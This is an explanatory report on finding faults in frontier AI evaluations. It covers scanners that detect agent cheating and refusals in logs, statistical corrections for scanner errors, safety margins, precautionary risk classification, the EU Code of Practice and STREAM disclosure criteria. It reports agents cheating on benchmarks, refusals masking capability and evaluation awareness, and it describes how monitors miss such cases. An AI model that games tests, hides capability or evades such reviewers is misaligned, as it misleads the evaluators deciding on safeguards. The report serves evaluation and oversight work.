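1. *Define a validity target.* To show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, a few confirmed cases are enough, so the search should miss as little as possible. To estimate how a behaviour affects the score, the evaluator has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.
2. *Confirm that the essential information is there.* Nobody can judge whether an agent broke the rules without the full instructions it received.
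3. *Get reliable labels.* The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads examples, and narrows it into a rubric with definite conditions. People then label runs that played no part in writing the rubric, to check the automatic labels against theirs.
4. *Measure the link between labels and outcomes.* If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score.

For the fourth principle, Kirgis and colleagues suggest a *risk ratio*, the success rate of runs with a behaviour divided by the success rate of runs without it. They also warn against treating it as proof of cause. Suppose agents succeed in 80% of 100 easy runs and 20% of 100 hard runs, whether or not a tool fails, and a tool fails in 20 of the easy runs and 80 of the hard ones. Runs with a tool failure then succeed 32% of the time and runs without one 68%, a risk ratio of about 0.5, even though the failures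 had no effect on success. Comparing runs of the same task avoids this error, and repairing the tool and running the tasks again directly tests whether the failures affect success.

### How scanners work

A *scanner* is any automatic method for finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric. Dubois and colleagues built one to find refusals on Cybench. Their first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed refusals that were worded differently. They replaced it with a language model that put each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal with no attempt at the task. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the run, so they rewrote its instructions.

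On 400 labelled runs, the scanner identified which runs contained a refusal with an F1 score of 0.998. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) It chose the right category 99.0% of the time. Three problems make these figures less reliable than they appear. The paper names the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. A single researcher supplied the labels. The team also used mistakes in these runs to improve a definition and then tested the new version on the same runs, which goes against the third principle of Kirgis and colleagues.

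Cheating is harder to define than refusal, and CAISI uses three reviewing models to find it. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewer receives:

- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything new;
- the full log;
- the original score and the intended solution.

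For each kind of cheating it detects, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system averages the reviewers' scores, and CAISI's published counts include a run as a detection if the average is at least 5. For example, scores of 8, 6 and 2 average 5.3, so the run counts.

Using several models as reviewers reduces the effect of any one model's mistake. If three reviewers each wrongly flagged 10% of clean runs, independently of one another, two or more would wrongly flag the same run in only 2.8% of cases. The real gain is probably smaller, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

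CAISI began with oversensitive reviewers, for instance by asking them to flag every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but never see a case that the scanner missed. It then used the reviewers' disagreements to decide which rules to rewrite. Clearer instructions to the tested agents also reduced false alarms, because they gave the reviewers definite rules to apply.

### Correcting for a scanner's mistakes

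Suppose a scanner flags 6% of successful runs as cheating. Earlier checks against human labels showed that it finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of clean runs. If p is the true rate of cheating, then

0.06 = 0.80p + 0.03(1 − p),

which gives

p = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 3.9%.

In 1,000 successful runs, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 31 | 8 | 39 |
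| Clean | 29 | 932 | 961 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Almost half of the flagged runs are clean, so publishing 6% would overstate the cheating by about half.

The estimated rate of cheating depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is 2% instead of 3%, the estimate is 5.1%, and if it is 4%, the estimate is 2.6%. An evaluator who saw six false alarms in 200 clean runs could conclude only that the false alarm rate is between about 1.4% and 6.4%, so the true rate of cheating could be anywhere from zero to 5.9%.

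It is better to have people read the 60 flagged runs. If they confirm 31, the false alarms drop out, and the evaluator only has to correct for missed cases by dividing by the scanner's 80% detection rate, which gives 31 / 0.80 ≈ 39. If the 80% figure comes from 40 known cases, of which the scanner found 32, its uncertainty interval is about 65% to 90%, which puts the true rate between roughly 3.5% and 4.8%. This range leaves out random variation in which runs the model produced, but it is much narrower than the range from zero to 5.9%, and it requires reading 60 runs instead of 200.

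Both corrections assume that the scanner is as accurate on the new model's logs as on the labelled ones. It may miss more cheating if the new model cheats in an unfamiliar way. The International Network mentions another technique, *prediction-powered inference*, that checks the scanner on the new model's logs. People label a random sample of them, and the evaluator adjusts the scanner's overall rate by its average error in that sample. If the scanner flags 6% of all runs but overstates the rate by two percentage points in the sample, the corrected rate is 4%. The sample has to be large when the behaviour is rare.

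### Comparing scores and rerunning

The International Network suggests comparing scores on the exploratory set with published scores, but a set of two to five tasks can reveal only a severe fault. A model that solves 80% of tasks overall will solve three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison after the full run.

Comparing scores can also introduce a bias. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals because the model had done unexpectedly badly, and they might have missed the refusals if its score had been plausible. If evaluators look for bugs only when a result surprises them, the errors they miss will tend to be ones that produce the results they expected. They can avoid this by doing the same checks on every run.

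When an evaluator finds a fault, they search the saved logs to see which other tasks it affected. For example, if a tool is broken in one task, a search for its error message may show that it affected 12 of 100 tasks. The evaluator repairs the tool and reruns every attempt at those 12 tasks for every model in the comparison. This includes the attempts that passed, because rerunning only the failures would inflate the score. The evaluator then reads some of the new logs to check whether the repair introduced new faults.

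### Where the guidance agrees and what it leaves out

NIST's draft covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network follows the same order but leaves out the interpretation of results. Dubois and colleagues work from existing logs and describe how to read them in much more detail. All three start from a stated purpose. Like the Network, Dubois and colleagues say that people have to check automatic labels against their own judgement.

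This agreement isn't independent confirmation. CAISI, part of NIST, wrote the draft. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, also by CAISI, says that CAISI contributed practices to the joint paper too. NIST reports that the Network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. If CAISI's experience misled it on some point, all three documents could contain the same mistake.

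The Network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people. It refers readers elsewhere for the scaffolds, reliability and isolation of agents. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers present their findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to NIST's draft.

The Network doesn't know which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. Dubois and colleagues don't know how many labelled runs a scanner needs. They labelled 25% of their data, following earlier work, but the right number depends more on how rare the behaviour is than on the size of the dataset. They explain how to measure a scanner's errors but don't give a formula for correcting the final rate.

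### Is log analysis worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis can cost much less than the run itself, because an agent processes its growing record at every step, while a reviewing model reads the finished log only a few times. They are answering the objection that the money would be better spent on more tasks or more attempts. If an agent takes 200 steps that each add 500 tokens, the finished log has 100,000 tokens, but the agent processes about 10 million if it rereads everything at each step. Three reviewing models that each read the log once per round over five rounds of testing process 1.5 million tokens, or 15% of the agent's total. If they asked ten questions in separate passes, they would process 15 million, more than the agent did.

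Scanning every log is practical for a few well-chosen questions. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 per question to scan 90 long logs, or 33p per log. At that rate, asking one question about all 6,390 logs would cost around £2,100. Staff time may cost more. Many of the institute's logs had over 10,000 words, which take about 40 minutes to read, so reading 60 flagged runs in full would take a working week. Scanners that cite message numbers greatly reduce this time because reviewers can go straight to the cited messages.

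When a fault is systematic, running more attempts is a poor substitute for analyzing the logs. Doubling the runs of the model that refused 30% of the time would have reduced the random error in its score but not the error caused by the refusals.

Another objection is that language models are unreliable judges, so each evaluator would need another to check it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a specific behaviour in a log is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The results for refusals support them. On τ-Bench Airline, however, a quarter to a third of the tasks that the models flagged had no fault, so human checking was essential. Human checking also removes the need for further evaluators, provided that people can agree on the right label. They can usually agree on whether an agent ran a forbidden command, but they have much less evidence for judging whether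 a model privately suspected a test. Dubois and colleagues list the best method for detecting such evaluation awareness as an open question.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that benchmark designers can foresee every shortcut as tasks get longer, though they accept that better benchmarks would in theory make log analysis unnecessary. The evidence so far supports their doubt, since SWE-bench Verified still had dozens of flawed tests after expert review.

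But the objection is right that prevention is better where possible. Removing a version history stops every model from using it, while a scanner may miss some of the agents that do. A short quiz with a sound answer key also needs much less log reading than a task with hundreds of steps. Log reading also can't make a test relevant if its tasks have little to do with the claim.

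## How should decisions allow for flawed evaluations?

Even careful checks miss some faults, and a company often has to decide whether to release a model before it knows which results are wrong. Developers' safety frameworks mostly rely on thresholds. If tests suggest that a model has crossed one, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level in biology and chemistry for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, as Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) explains.

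A false negative can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards, but a false positive also does harm, because filters block legitimate biologists and security researchers and a useful product is released late.

A simple rule is to use safeguards when the loss they are expected to prevent exceeds their cost. If safeguards cost C, releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss L, and they would prevent a share s of that loss, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds C/(sL). If the loss is 50 times the cost of fully effective safeguards, the cut-off is 2%. In the earlier example, doubt about the test raised the chance of danger after a negative result from 1.2% to 4.6%, enough to reverse the decision. Nobody can estimate L well for a pandemic, but the larger it is, the more a small doubt about the test matters.

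### A margin below the threshold

Companies can allow for doubt about an evaluation by acting before the score reaches the danger threshold. The European Commission's Code of Practice asks them to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, later improvements in the model, and the chance that people will get round safeguards. The Code gives no figures for this margin, so each company has to work out its own.

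Suppose a company would consider a model dangerous if it could answer 60% of a large pool of laboratory questions, and tests it on 100 of them. The company thinks better prompting could add 10 points and expects the model to gain another 5 before the next test. Both would raise the model's score above what the company measures now, so it subtracts them in full from the 60% threshold, which gives 45%. It then subtracts about 8 more points (1.645 standard errors) to allow for chance, so it should act at a measured score of 37%. The company should estimate the 10 points, rather than guess, by comparing its first scores for older models with the best scores anyone later got from them.

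A test that is easier than the real task also leaves a margin for error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test rules out a model's ability to give expert-level laboratory help, because the real work is much harder than the questions.

However, easy tests soon stop distinguishing between strong models. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, where a model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but the easier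 format may well have hidden an improvement.

### When a capability can't be ruled out

A safety margin can cover only errors whose size the company can estimate. If a model refuses every question and the grader counts the refusals as inability, the model scores zero, and no sensible margin would help. The alternative is to treat the model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't.

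OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. According to the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, the model scored similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI product had been classified as High in biology, so a clear jump in scores doesn't seem to explain the change. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same precautionary reason for that model's classification.

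In February 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex extended the approach to cybersecurity, where it was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up, in cybersecurity. Because of that doubt, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It named Astra its first Critical model 25 days later, on 1 September, and began a limited release on 3 September.

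NTI's *Risky Business* praises the ChatGPT agent decision as a model for other developers. However, a weakness of precaution is that it makes the case for release depend on the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI could previously argue that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities. A company that gives up this argument needs sound tests of its safeguards.

The label also becomes less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treats two more models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether a company found strong evidence of danger or merely couldn't rule it out. The company should say which, and name the results that would justify a lower classification, so that a precautionary label can eventually be lifted.

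### Agreement between different kinds of evidence

Evidence from another kind of test can resolve some of the doubt about an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues want long, realistic tasks to complement benchmarks because the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, a benchmark may have a faulty answer key and a laboratory trial with novices may have a small sample, but neither flaw affects the other test.

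Agreement between tests is much weaker evidence if the tests share a fault. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each test's misses come from the same cause, such as a model version that refuses both sets of tasks, both miss it about 11% of the time.

The chance of missing a dangerous model also depends on whether tests must agree before a model is called dangerous or before it is called safe. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer raises the risk level only if at least three of five conditions hold, such as beating human experts on two benchmarks. If a dangerous model meets each condition 70% of the time, independently, this rule misses it 16% of the time. If one test is broken and never finds danger, the rule misses it 35% of the time. A safer rule requires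 tests to agree before a model is called safe, and lets one strong, well-checked sign of danger trigger safeguards.

| Response | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Errors of roughly known size | Useless if the test is badly broken |
| Precautionary classification | Errors of unknown size | Restricts harmless models and relies on the safeguards |
| Agreement between kinds of evidence | Faults confined to one test | Slow, and misleading if the tests share a fault |

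A company can combine these approaches by applying precautionary safeguards first, collecting different evidence while the safeguards are in force, and lifting them only if the results stay below the threshold with the margin included.

### What the EU asks and what it can enforce

The EU Code follows much the same order. A company that signs it defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary.

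Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the rigorous evaluations it requires. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. If the company found nobody, it must treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty.

The company then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples have an 83% chance of including a fault that affects 30% of runs, but only a 23% chance of including one that affects 5%.

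Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests, which gives the company a reason to disclose a faulty score it knows about.

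Finding a fault that the company has missed takes expert staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office's safety unit had too few specialists, and wanted the unit to grow to 100 people.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Researchers outside government usually have to judge an evaluation from the developer's public report. STREAM is a voluntary standard for such reports, covering benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

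| Group | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would indicate or rule out the capability, and a sample question |
| Test and grading | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, and the reliability of the graders |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and budgets |
| Performance | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
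| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, expected near-term progress, time spent considering the results, and any disagreements |

A developer can leave dangerous details out of its report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them.

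Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On seven criteria, no report met the minimum. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or an account of what results would have disproved its conclusion. All three came out before STREAM, so they aren't evidence of whether developers have since adopted it, but they were among the most detailed reports of their time.

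Omissions from a report can hide an alarming result. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws.

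### The access outside evaluators need

Some faults remain invisible in even a complete report, so an outsider has to test the model. The access required depends on the suspected fault. Most of the following comes from the options that Charnock and colleagues describe:

| Possible fault | Access that helps to detect it |
|---|---|
| The model refused, and the grader recorded inability | A helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning |
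| Hidden instructions held the model back | The system prompt and the settings used |
| Weak prompting missed a capability | Permission to fine-tune, and time to build new tests |
| Too few answers made the score noisy | The probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens |
| The company's own test was faulty | Its methods, full logs and any conflicting results |

Charnock and colleagues group these options into three levels. The first, which they think may be enough for a minor update, lets evaluators send prompts and read answers but gives them little background information. The second adds fine-tuning, some of the model's internal data and substantial information about the company's own tests. They suggest the third, full access to the model's internal workings, when a release depends on the results.

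Companies sometimes offer a statement in place of data. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but it would also have been true if both had made the same mistake.

Giving evaluators more access also increases the risk for the company, since token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers limits this risk. Evaluators who start with an early checkpoint to gain time need to run a short repeat test on the final version.

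### Are imperfect benchmarks still useful?

Kapoor and colleagues criticise benchmarks but still call them "highly useful", partly because they give researchers a shared, standardised target. The argument for using flawed benchmarks is strongest when the errors are known and stable. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will score 72%, and one that can solve 60% will score 54%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right, and anyone who knows about the fault can correct the scores by dividing them by 0.9.

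McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers' reports often don't support safety claims with the kind of evidence that makes scientific claims credible. They cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning about relying on a company's evidence for its own product. Unintentional flaws can also mislead. On the same benchmark, a model that can solve 54% of the sound tasks will score about 49% because some tasks are impossible. If the danger threshold is 50% and nobody has noticed the impossible tasks, the company will wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

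The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an error that affects every model equally can leave a ranking intact, but not a comparison with a fixed threshold. Stability is also harder to establish than it sounds, because models can pass some broken tasks through memorisation or weak tests. This is one reason OpenAI stopped recommending two coding benchmarks.

No benchmark is free of unexamined faults, so a ban on using imperfect scores would leave companies to decide mostly on opinion. A workable standard would require a documented search for a test's main faults before a low score can justify fewer safeguards. A high score from an unexamined test can still justify temporary precautions while someone checks the test.

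### What a correction should contain

Correcting a number in a table isn't enough if a company has already acted on it. A correction should identify the fault, the results it affects, the direction of the error, and any decision that the company needs to reopen. The virology test shows what one might look like:

| Part | Illustrative entry for o3 |
|---|---|
| Fault | The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate strong models |
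| Affected results | The comparison of o3 with o1, and other comparisons that used this format |
| Direction of error | Probably understates the newer model's progress |
| Decision to reopen | Whether o3 belonged below High in biology |

The later scores of 44% and 35% don't prove that the classification was wrong, since OpenAI also relied on other tests. But unlike a revised score alone, this correction would show readers which decision to question.

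If an evaluation error made a model look too safe, the company should restore precautions before completing the new assessment. If the error made the model look too dangerous, existing safeguards can stay until someone has checked the correction. The company benefits from such a correction, so outsiders have good reason to examine it closely.

Under the EU Code, a company that has reason to think its risk assessment is materially inaccurate must carry out a full new assessment and update its report, with a dated changelog that explains how and why the report changed. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The Code doesn't explicitly require the changelog to record whether the earlier assessment overstated or understated the risk.

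An error can also affect a newer model that the Code exempted from some duties because it seemed as safe as an older one. If a correction means that the older model no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or bring the newer model under the full rules. Until then, the newer model can stay on the market even though the comparison no longer holds, unless the company has other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable.
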